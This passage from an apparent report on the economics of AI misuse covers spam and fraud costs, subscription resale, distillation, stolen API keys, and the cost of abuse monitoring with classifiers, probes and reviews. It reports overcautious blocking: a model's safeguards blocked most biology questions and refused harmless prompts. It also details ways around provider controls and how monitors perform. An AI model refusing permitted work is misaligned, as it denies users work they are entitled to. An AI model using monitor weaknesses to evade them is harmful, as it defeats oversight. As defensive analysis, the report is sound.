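|---|---|---|---|
| One personalised email | 500 input, 500 output | 2.4 cents | 0.03 cents |
| One social media post | 500 input, 100 output | 0.8 cents | 0.01 cents |
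| One long scam conversation | 40,000 input, 10,000 output | 72 cents | 0.9 cents |
| One search of a program for flaws | 20 million cached input, 1 million input, 200,000 output | $20 | 40 cents |

Bulk email is the misuse most sensitive to token prices. A million personalised emails would cost $24,000 with Fable on the API, $600 with Fable on a plan 40 times cheaper, and $300 with Luna. Storm's pharmacy emails brought in about $8 per million, so personalising them would lose money even with Luna unless it raised sales almost fortyfold. But Laurie and Clayton used press reports from 2002 and 2003 to estimate a usual response rate of about 0.003%, hundreds of times higher than Storm's. At that rate, an advertiser earning $50 per response would make $1,500 per million emails. That would cover Luna or the discounted plan, but not Fable at API prices.

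A spammer can also send one model-written email to a million people, which makes the token cost negligible. The price of tokens therefore matters only when each spam message is different.

Fraud that depends on long conversations can earn much more per token. Suppose each victim loses $1,000 and one conversation in 200 succeeds, for an expected yield of $5 per conversation. If other costs are $3 per conversation, the fraud is profitable with either model. A higher token price would still make the least promising targets unprofitable. The lowest chance of success at which the fraud breaks even is (p·t + o)/v, which is 3.7 in 1,000 with Fable at API prices, 3.0 in 1,000 on the discounted plan, and almost the same as that with Luna. The 40-fold discount lowers this threshold by only about a fifth because most of the cost isn't tokens.

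Influence campaigns, which use fake accounts to spread political messages, are harder to fit into the rule because their sponsors often want votes or confusion instead of money. In that case v is whatever the sponsor is willing to pay. Ten thousand posts would cost $80 with Fable and $1 with Luna, both small sums compared with one employee's salary. A sponsor who pays staff to run the accounts is unlikely to stop because tokens cost more.

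A frontier provider's price could matter most in the search for software flaws, because searching takes a lot of tokens and a small model may not be able to do it at all. A search costs $20 at Fable's API price and would cost 50 cents on the discounted plan. If one search in 100 finds a flaw that an attacker can sell for $10,000, the expected yield is $100 per search, which is profitable at either price. If the flaw sells for only $1,000, the expected yield is $10, which is profitable only on the discounted plan.

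Companies checking their own software for flaws pay the same prices as attackers. If a provider doubled its price to discourage attackers, some of those companies would search less, and more flaws would remain for attackers to find. Whether the higher price helps depends on whether attackers or these companies cut back more.

Distilling a model also takes so many tokens that their price matters to whoever is doing it, whereas someone seeking help with a weapon needs too few tokens for the price to matter.

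### How a cap limits accounts

If a message costs 5 cents to generate at metered prices and earns 1 cent, it is unprofitable no matter how many accounts the sender has. Under a capped subscription, the same message can be profitable, and the sender is limited only by how many accounts they can open and keep.

Suppose a $200 monthly plan covers $8,000 of use at API prices. At $10 per million tokens, that is 800 million tokens a month, or 160,000 messages of 5,000 tokens each. If each message earns 1 cent and the sender has no other costs, they make $1,600 a month and keep $1,400 after paying for the plan. To make ten times as much, they need ten accounts.

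The provider can limit this by closing accounts sooner, as the phone companies did. The sender earns the $200 back after 20,000 messages, a little over half of the first week's allowance, and loses money if the provider closes the account before then. The provider can also make each new account more expensive to open, for example with an identity check.

How much that would help depends on what an account is worth to the misuser. Morin's figures imply that a free GitHub account earned the mining group only a few cents a month. The group automated sign-ups and kept opening accounts, though even a tiny cost per account should have been enough to stop it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022. An AI subscription that earns a misuser $1,400 a month would justify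 much more effort, such as paying people to pass the identity checks.

### How misuse responds to price

The rule gives the price at which an act stops being profitable, but a provider also needs to know how much misuse is close to breaking even. If most misuse earns either a tiny fraction of a cent or hundreds of dollars per message, halving or doubling the token price will hardly change the total amount of misuse.

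No study has measured how much token prices limit misuse of AI. The older cases don't settle the question either. India introduced its minimum price alongside other rules against spam, and abuse on GitHub rose because cryptocurrency became more valuable, not because computing became cheaper. GitLab's card requirement made accounts harder to open but left the computing free. Economists have much better estimates of how price affects ordinary households' internet use, because they could observe that use at many different prices.

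AI providers could study their own price changes to learn whether higher token prices reduce misuse. When OpenAI halved the allowance on its $200 plan, it doubled the price per token for anyone who was using the whole allowance. OpenAI could compare the change in detected abuse on that plan with the change on its other plans. The comparison would miss abuse that OpenAI never detected, and some misusers who left might have moved to another company's model.

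## What do misusers pay when access is resold or stolen?

Misusers can buy access to frontier models from resellers at a large discount, or use stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill. List prices therefore show only what a misuser pays when buying directly from the company that runs the model.

### Two prices for one service

According to SemiAnalysis's June 2026 tests, a subscriber who uses all of Anthropic's $200 plan pays 2.5 cents for tokens that would cost an API customer a dollar. The subscriber can resell access at almost any price between the two and make a profit, while the buyer still pays less than the API price. Providers' terms forbid such resale.

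Resellers on the Chinese market commonly charge 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, according to Qian, who investigated the trade for the publication ChinaTalk in May 2026. A reseller who sold the plan's whole $8,000 allowance at that price would take in $1,120 a month and keep $920 after paying the fee. Selling 18% of the allowance would cover the fee. These figures leave out the reseller's other costs, such as finding customers and replacing accounts that the provider closes.

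Providers can afford to charge a flat fee because light users offset heavy ones. Resale also undermines this, because a reseller can keep one plan busy day and night by sharing it among many customers. At a 75% gross margin on API prices, Anthropic loses $1,800 a month on a fully used plan, about twice what the reseller gains.

The plan's weekly limit stops the reseller from selling a whole month's use on the first day. At 14 cents on the dollar, the reseller makes about $260 from one week's allowance, which covers the fee within the first week. At 5 cents, covering the fee takes just over two weeks. If the provider usually closes such accounts within a few days, a reseller who relies on paid plans has to charge more or find another source of income.

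The next table applies these prices to the earlier example of a scam message that takes 5,000 tokens and earns 1 cent, again with an API price of $10 per million tokens and no other costs.

| Source of the tokens | Price of a dollar's worth | Cost of one message | Result per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | $1.00 | 5 cents | loses 4 cents |
| Reseller at 30% of the API price | 30 cents | 1.5 cents | loses 0.5 cents |
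| Reseller at 14% | 14 cents | 0.7 cents | gains 0.3 cents |
| Reseller at 5% | 5 cents | 0.25 cents | gains 0.75 cents |
| The sender's own $200 plan, fully used | 2.5 cents | 0.125 cents | gains 0.875 cents |
| A key the sender stole | zero | zero | gains 1 cent |

Senders who can use a whole plan get cheaper tokens by subscribing than by going through a reseller, but a reseller lets them buy as little as they like. Someone sending only 10,000 messages would earn $100 from them. They would lose $100 if they subscribed to the $200 plan, but make $30 if they bought the tokens they needed from the reseller for $70. Resale therefore gives small-scale misusers much of the discount they could otherwise get only by running a large operation.

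Telephone companies have a similar problem, known as bypass fraud. The phone company in the receiving country charges by the minute for calls from abroad. A fraudster can avoid that charge by bringing the call into the country over the internet and then placing a local call from a SIM card on a flat-rate plan. To the phone company, this looks like a local call from one of its own customers.

In an invented example, a phone company charges 20 cents a minute for foreign calls and $20 a month for a plan with unlimited local calls. A SIM used ten hours a day carries 18,000 minutes of calls a month, for which the company would have charged $3,600 at the foreign rate. A fraudster who sells those minutes at 5 cents each takes in $900 from a $20 plan.

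AI resale works the same way in that the seller charges one group a flat price and another a metered price, and can't easily tell which group is using the service. The phone company loses the charges for the many foreign calls that would have been made anyway. An AI provider loses less in sales, because many of the resellers' customers couldn't have bought from it at all, but it has to pay for the computing. Customers are also less certain of what they're getting from an AI reseller, which can answer with a cheaper model and keep a copy of everything they write, whereas a bypassed call still reaches the right person.

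### Who buys and who sells

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". Each runs a server outside China that receives a customer's request, sends it to the provider through an account the reseller controls, and passes back the answer. Qian found that customers included professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists, and businesses that use the models in their own products.

Many buyers have no official way to get access. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve. Other buyers could get access but can't afford the API price. Qian relied on public listings and informal conversations and doesn't estimate how many buyers intend harm. The share is probably small, since many people want cheap tokens for ordinary programming.

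Most sellers specialise. Some supply accounts, others run the servers, and smaller resellers buy from them in bulk and sell to individuals. When a provider shuts down one server's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and somebody else can connect them again.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, reported discounts of 70% to 90% in August 2026, the same range as Qian. Its researchers found more than half a dozen services advertised on underground forums and messaging apps. Two had accidentally published their user numbers. Both had fewer than 1,000 users, and one had 881. Some Chinese services are far larger. Unit 42 reports that transfer stations can send tens of millions of requests a day.

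Free credits can be another source of cheap tokens, besides flat-rate plans. The service with 881 users said on its website that it used accounts with $100 of free credit from Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token, so each $100 credit would bring in $5 to $15. Another service told customers that it used credits meant for start-ups, although Okta's test didn't confirm this. Anthropic offers start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credits, and Google offers up to $350,000. A reseller with $350,000 in credits would have as much to sell as one with 3,500 of Amazon's $100 credits.

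Resellers also buy other people's unused allowances and misuse discounts meant for companies and universities. Some accounts are paid for with stolen bank cards, but Qian couldn't establish how much of the supply comes from card fraud.

If providers ended every flat-rate subscription, resellers would lose an important source of access, but they could still use free credits and stolen cards on metered accounts. Free trials attract abuse even at companies that don't sell general-purpose models. Okta counted more than 105,000 suspicious attempts to sign up for one AI video service over three years, all from 251 internet addresses.

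### What the buyer actually gets

Customers who pay a reseller's low advertised price don't always get the model they asked for. Qian describes an audit of 17 resellers in which researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, found that many supplied a different model. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for the official service.

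A reseller can turn a discount into an overcharge by substituting a cheaper model. At 14% of the list price, a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $5.60. If the reseller supplies GPT-6 Luna instead, which lists at 50 cents, the customer pays about eleven times its list price. A spammer might never notice, but someone looking for flaws in software may need the stronger model, so they can't rely on the discount to make their work cheaper.

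A reseller can also use more tokens than the job needs. If it moves a customer between accounts, it loses the cache, and the model has to process the conversation's history again at full price. For 100,000 tokens of history on Claude Opus 5.5, a reseller at 14% of the official price would charge 5.6 cents without the cache, nearly three times the 2 cents Anthropic charges with it. The official API may therefore be cheaper for a long agent job that mostly rereads its own history.

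Some buyers get nothing. One seller offered Okta's researchers an account with the video service for $40, falsely claiming that it would turn into a paid membership after the free trial. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. If a quarter of such purchases are worthless, buyers pay on average a third more than the advertised price for each one that works.

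Resellers can also earn money by selling their customers' conversations. Their servers handle every request and answer, and records of an agent solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers say that selling these logs is the real business and that cheap access is just a way to attract customers. Qian could not verify how common this is, but collections of Claude's answers circulate publicly with no clear origin.

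A reseller who pays for plans can make money charging 14 cents on the dollar without selling logs, as long as its accounts last more than about a week. Income from logs matters more if accounts last only a few days or the price is very low, and it could even make giving access away worthwhile. Customers would then pay nothing for tokens, even though the provider had not cut its price or raised its caps.

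### What distillation would cost

Distillation is the best-documented misuse of pooled accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

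Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from the technical details of requests, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It hasn't released enough of this evidence for outsiders to check the claim. The alleged campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic also says it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

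Anthropic doesn't give token counts or costs. The table shows the estimated bill for 13 million exchanges at late-2026 Opus 5.5 prices, under four assumptions about their length. The campaign used earlier models, so these are estimates of what similar work would cost now.

| Assumed tokens in each exchange | Bill at API prices | From a reseller at 14% | On fully used $200 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
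| 500 input, 500 output | $156,000 | $22,000 | $3,900 |
| 2,000 input, 4,000 output | $1.14 million | $160,000 | $29,000 |
| 40,000 cached input, 4,000 new input, 2,000 output | $832,000 | $116,000 | $21,000 |
| 44,000 new input, 2,000 output | $2.81 million | $393,000 | $70,000 |

The last column assumes that a plan provides usage worth 40 times its fee at API prices for every kind of work, which can't be exactly right. The last two rows describe one step of an agent's work, with and without a cache, and may be closest to what MiniMax wanted. On those assumptions, the metered bill would be about $0.8 million to $2.8 million, and subscriptions could cut it to under $100,000.

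A saving of that size would matter a great deal to a university group but much less to a company that trains large models, since even $2.8 million is small compared with its computing costs. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost only about $32,000 at API prices, even under the most expensive assumption. A higher token price would have made these campaigns more expensive, but it probably wouldn't have stopped them. The companies couldn't buy openly from Anthropic at any price, so they needed resellers mainly for access.

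The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. At 6.4 cents each, the figure behind the table's third row, that comes to $43 of use per account, a tiny part of what a $200 plan allows in a month. So most of the accounts were not full-price plans that the companies used to their limits for distillation alone. They may have been small or short-lived, or they may have been used mostly for other customers' requests.

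Anthropic describes one resale network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. The volume of ordinary resale traffic can easily hide a distillation campaign. A reseller that handles 20 million requests a day sends more in one day than Anthropic counted in all three campaigns combined.

A White House memo of 23 April 2026 also warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese organisations through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Qian thinks both the White House and Anthropic misunderstand the market by treating the accounts as tools that a few AI companies set up for themselves. She sees the companies as customers of a much bigger trade that would exist without them. This partly matches Anthropic's own description, in which the companies used commercial services that resell access.

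The disagreement affects what a provider could achieve by stopping the three companies. If resellers sell their logs, a company can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, and the provider would see only programmers asking ordinary questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks on Google and its customers, also reports frequent distillation attempts by private companies, so Anthropic isn't the only target.

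### Stolen keys and the victims' bills

Misusers can also avoid metered charges by stealing an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense until the owner or the provider notices. Sysdig, a security company, traces this kind of theft, now often called LLMjacking, to May 2024 and says it has since grown into an organised resale market.

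Stolen access can leave a small business with a very large bill. Three developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their key to run up $82,000 in two days, Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The daily charges were nearly 7,000 times their usual level. The developers said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. In April, a software architect found a $25,000 charge for use he had not authorised, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026).

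Larger organisations have lost more. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated thefts at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations. Unit 42 has also dealt with thefts of nearly $1 million, in which a reseller was using the stolen credentials within minutes of their exposure.

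The owner of the key doesn't always bear the loss. In March 2026, a thief stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Over three weeks, the thief used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free (METR, 2026), so METR didn't have to pay. The developer lost the cost of serving the tokens, which would be about $150,000 at a 75% margin.

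In October, attackers broke into Railway, a company that runs software for other businesses, and copied AI keys that its customers had stored there. The resulting charges came to about $740,000, according to TechRadar (2026). Railway asked the AI providers for refunds and promised to cover whatever they refused to pay. In *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the attack, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write that they believe the thieves wanted keys to sell to resellers for use in distillation. If they are right, Railway's customers were billed for generating another company's training data.

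Unit 42 warns that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. Yet a refund costs a provider much less than the amount on the bill, because part of that amount is the provider's margin. If Google also has a 75% margin, cancelling the Mexican developers' $82,000 bill would cost it about $20,500. A company that passes requests on to other companies' models probably has to pay those companies for the stolen tokens, so a refund would cost it a larger share of the bill. OpenRouter, one such company, declined to give refunds in the Railway case, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

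People who use stolen tokens sometimes pay for them. Mandiant sees some criminals concentrate on breaking in while others run services that combine stolen access and resell it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one service that Google believes runs on stolen keys and that sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. An honest provider would lose money on that plan if its customers ran agents all day. A reseller using stolen keys can afford any amount of use because the victims pay for each extra token.

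Reselling tokens also earns a thief much more than mining cryptocurrency. By Morin's estimate, mining on GitHub earned about $133 for every $100,000 of computing. Resold at 14 cents on the dollar, $100,000 of stolen tokens would bring in $14,000. Mining would earn more on better-suited machines, but the size of the gap helps explain why Google expects criminals to prioritize stealing AI access over hijacking computers for mining.

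### What a spending limit changes

A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key and makes the key worth less to a thief. If the developers in Mexico had been able to set a firm limit of $500 a month, they could have lost no more than that. At 14 cents on the dollar, $500 of tokens would bring a thief $70, compared with about $11,500 for the $82,000 of use. A thief would need more than 160 keys with $500 limits to have as much to sell.

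OpenAI, Anthropic and some other providers let customers cap usage on their keys, according to Okta. Customers have reasons not to set the cap very low, since a thief who reaches it also stops the owner's program from working, and a growing business may not know how many tokens it will need next month. Unit 42 found that many providers set no limit by default, to avoid interrupting their customers' work.

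METR couldn't have set a limit on its stolen key, because the provider didn't offer one for keys of that kind. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no bill on which to notice the theft. Its staff were also used to running very large tests, so heavy use didn't look strange to them. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, but at $100,000 a day, leaving an alert until the end of a weekend could cost $200,000.

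A spending limit also fails if the thief controls the account that sets it, so it protects a customer best when the thief has only the key. Unit 42 describes attackers who use stolen administrator accounts to create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off alerts.

The usage cap on a flat-rate subscription automatically limits the customer's bill if their login is stolen. A thief can use up the allowance on a $200 plan, but the owner still owes only $200 unless they have turned on usage credits. The owner temporarily loses the use of the plan, and the provider bears most of the financial loss. Under metered pricing without a spending limit, the customer bears most of the loss unless the provider gives a refund.

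### Who is asking?

Resale also makes it harder for a provider to judge requests. Providers normally rely partly on who pays for the account and what else that person has asked. When a hundred people share an account, a suspicious question may come from a different customer than the harmless ones before and after it, and the provider sees the reseller's server instead of the customer's own connection.

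Closing the account interrupts service for all hundred customers, most of whom probably just wanted help with their code, but it doesn't stop the one who asked the suspicious question. That customer can carry on through another account, and Qian reports that resellers can replace a closed one within hours. Identity checks have a similar weakness, because they establish who holds the account, not who is typing. If an account approved for sensitive biology or security work ended up in a reseller's pool, every customer of that reseller could get access the provider meant for one person.

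The provider can still read the requests, so it can refuse a dangerous question or pass it to a weaker model without knowing who asked. Large campaigns also tend to send similar requests, even across many accounts. Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns partly because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. It also used Clio, its system for finding patterns across conversations, to uncover a network of automated accounts that wrote search engine spam.

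Someone who needs only a few answers leaves much less of a pattern. Twenty long exchanges with Fable cost $5.60 at list price and would cost 78 cents from a reseller charging 14% of that. Someone planning a serious attack might use a reseller because many accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for a name, but wouldn't do it to save $4.82. However, they would also be giving a stranger a written record of their plans.

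## What does it cost to monitor use?

The cost of abuse monitoring has three main parts, and each grows with something different:

C = m·T + r·F + k·N

The provider screens T tokens at a cost of m per token, sends F cases to human reviewers at r per case, and checks N accounts at k per account.

Suppose a provider screens 500 billion tokens in a month at 10 cents per million, reviews 100,000 cases at $2 each and checks 50,000 accounts at $1.50 each. It pays $50,000 for screening, $200,000 for review and $75,000 for account checks, or $325,000 in all. If traffic doubles and the screen flags the same share of it, screening and review costs both double, which adds $250,000 to the bill even if the provider has no new accounts to check.

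Honest users bear a cost too. If the provider wrongly blocks W honest requests, and each block costs the user h in lost time or a worse answer, monitoring costs another h·W. People also lose some privacy when a company keeps and reads what they write, a loss that is harder to value in money.

### False alarms when abuse is rare

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a provider's conversations is abusive. Its screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100 million conversations, it flags:

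| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 99,990,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 108,990 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right, although the screen clears 999 of every 1,000 honest conversations. At $2 a review, checking them all costs about $218,000, or $24 for each abusive conversation found. In general, if b is the share of conversations that are abusive, d the share of those that the screen catches and e the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, then:

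share of flags that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·e)

When abuse is very rare, nearly all the review money pays for reviewing honest conversations. Halving the false-alarm rate would save about $100,000, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would add only $1,800. If 1 conversation in a million were abusive, reviewers would find 90 abusive conversations among 100,000 flags, at a cost of more than $2,200 per abusive conversation found.

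The $2 per case is an assumption, based on five minutes' work at $24 an hour. CostBench, a site that compares software prices, puts manual review of a flagged identity check at $2 to $10, though reading a conversation is a different job. At $10 a case, the reviews in the example would cost $1.09 million.

### A second screen for flagged cases

The provider can cut this bill by running a slower, more accurate screen on the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. Suppose this second screen costs 1 cent per conversation, keeps the flag on 90% of the abusive conversations it checks and removes it from 95% of the honest ones.

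| | Review every flag | Use a second screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of second screen | none | $1,090 |
| Cases for review | 108,990 | 13,100 |
| Share of cases that are abusive | 8% | 62% |
| Cost of review | $218,000 | $26,200 |
| Abusive conversations found | 9,000 | 8,100 |

The total falls to about $27,300. Running the second screen on all 100 million conversations would have cost $1 million.

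The provider misses 900 more abusive conversations this way, but it can recover most of them by making the first screen more sensitive. If the first screen caught 99% of abuse and wrongly flagged 1% of honest conversations, the second would check about a million conversations for $10,100. It would pass roughly 58,900 of them to reviewers, including 8,910 abusive ones, and review would cost $118,000. That is still a little over half the cost of using the first screen alone, and reviewers would find almost as much abuse.

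All of this depends on the two screens making different errors. If both wrongly flag the same harmless users, such as crime novelists, the second screen clears very few of the first one's false alarms.

### From a quarter of the computing to about one percent

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, from early 2025, were separate AI models that it trained on a written set of rules to recognise requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They added 23% to the cost of computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic then reduced both. They compared four systems, setting the computing cost of the old design at 100:

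| System | Computing cost of screening | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate screens for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Since the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate screening model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

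Most of the saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe. In the two-classifier system, the small classifier ran on every exchange and cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, which ran on about 10% of them. If the large classifier's cost per exchange is 1, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with 77% of that from the small classifier. The probe cost almost nothing and passed 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, which cut the total to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

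If the old design's screening still took 23% as much computing as the model itself, the newest system's would take about 0.8%. The newest system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% measured when the team rebuilt the old design for this comparison. The two middle systems had even lower rates. Comparing the newest system with the old design's original rate of 0.38% would overstate the drop in refusals.

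Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. They also found that the probe and the separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, so combining the probe with the classifier corrected more mistakes.

### How accurate are probes?

Screening every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The Google DeepMind team built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model. The probe they selected and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack requests. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also wrongly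 flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, compared with 0.3%.

Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate is high when abuse is rare. In the example with 100 million conversations, it would produce about 700,000 false alarms, which would cost $1.4 million to review. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues therefore counted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also tried letting the probe decide clear cases and sending the rest to Flash. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors. The saving is much more certain than the accuracy gain, which may not be real given the wide uncertainty in their results.

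*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. The team works at Reflection AI, which makes the Beam model that the probe monitors. They divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same text, caught 72.7%.

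At that setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful sessions and 5.44% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting cut the false alarm rate to 0.98% but caught only 80.2% of the harmful sessions. Many of the harmless test sessions were difficult to judge. On 3,217 everyday coding sessions, the looser setting flagged 0.56%. Kimi flagged 0.03% of them, but it scored each session as a whole rather than token by token.

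A probe that points to a particular passage could also save reviewers a lot of reading. The median test session was about 19,000 tokens, or 14,000 words, which would take most people about an hour to read. At $24 an hour, reading a whole session costs $24 instead of $2.

A probe still takes up some hardware. Beam ran on four GPUs, the chips that do the model's calculations. With 64 people using it at once, running the probe on the same chips cut the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but it required 25% more chips, so output per chip fell by about a fifth. A provider short of chips therefore gets more output from them by running the probe on the same GPUs as the model, unless several copies of the model can use the same extra GPU.

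Monitors that read text cost more to run as conversations grow. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors, some of which read only the agent's latest message. Others reread the whole conversation each time a message arrives, because the new message's purpose may depend on what came before. In a conversation of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, reading every message once takes 20,000 tokens, while rereading everything at each step takes 410,000. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper to process, but not free. The paper assumes that a provider can handle only a fixed share of false alarms, and it compares how much misuse each monitor finds within that limit.

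### Bans, appeals and reviewers

Anthropic combines automated classifiers with human review and can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a different kind of harm. Every extra classifier adds false alarms. If four classifiers each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of honest conversations, together they would wrongly flag 0.4%.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier reports give the number of bans for each half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026). The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, on the campaign site No AI Lockout, which repeats Anthropic's numbers.

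| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.7 |

These figures don't measure how much misuse there was. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from a country it doesn't serve or for breaking its terms of service, and one reseller can lose thousands of accounts. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement.

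The last column also doesn't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong person, because some honest users never appeal and reviewers may reject some appeals they should have accepted. The company accepted about 1 in 10 of the appeals it received in the first half of 2026, compared with about 1 in 30 in 2025, so mistakes may have become more common as bans increased.

Anthropic's enforcement figures don't include the number of people who do this work. At five minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours, or half a year's work for 37 people. At $2 each, they would cost about $800,000, or 0.005% of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the same six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at the same price would have cost $22.8 million, so software probably made most of those decisions.

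Some cases take far more than five minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted over eight months, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. For work like this, r includes the time of specialists who trace connected accounts and share what they find with the authorities.

### The price of an identity check

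Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists prices of $1.50 for checking an identity document against a selfie and 50 cents for looking up a US Social Security number. Anthropic uses Persona, whose basic plan cost $250 a month in October 2026, according to Trust Swiftly (2026), a competitor. The plan included 500 checks, with more at $1.50 each, so a customer that used exactly 500 would pay 50 cents per check. Didit (2026), another seller, charges 33 cents: 15 for checking the document, 10 for confirming that a live person is present, 5 for matching the face and 3 for examining the device and internet address.

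When software can't settle a check, a person has to, which raises k, the average cost per check. If people review 5% of all checks, at CostBench's figure of $2 to $10 per review, k rises by 10 to 50 cents.

Checking a paying customer is a small expense. At $1.50, a check takes 7.5% of the first month's fee on a $20 plan, and the provider may not need to repeat it. Free users are a bigger problem because they pay no fee to cover the check. At the same price, checking the roughly 50 million people who paid for ChatGPT in February 2026 would cost $75 million, and checking all 900 million weekly users would cost $1.35 billion. Even at 33 cents each, checking all weekly users would cost nearly $300 million. Big providers could probably negotiate lower prices.

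Identity checks reduce users' privacy. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a user's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page, shows that Persona holds the user's ID document and selfie. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic's contract allows Persona to use the data for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and requires Persona to delete the data on a schedule. Honest users still have to trust both companies with a passport photo to use the service.

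### What wrong blocks cost honest users

A provider could avoid the cost of review by automatically blocking every flagged conversation. In the original example, this would save $218,000 but wrongly block 99,990 conversations, so it is cheaper overall only if each mistake costs the user less than about $2.18. A student who has to rephrase a question may lose less than that, but a company whose coding agent stops halfway through a night's work could lose much more.

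Anthropic blocks some harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

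Anthropic said at the time that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to a news story, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. This figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If 4% of 100 million sessions were harmless but went to the weaker model, and users lost 10 cents' worth of quality in each, the loss would total $400,000, nearly twice the cost of human review in the example. The provider would notice this loss only through customers who left.

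### How pricing changes the bill

With flat-rate plans, the provider has more tokens to screen for each dollar it earns. In this table, three customers each pay $200 a month. The figures assume a 75% margin on API prices and the $8,000 allowance that SemiAnalysis measured in June 2026. The last two columns apply the 23% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers and the roughly 0.8% overhead of its newer system.

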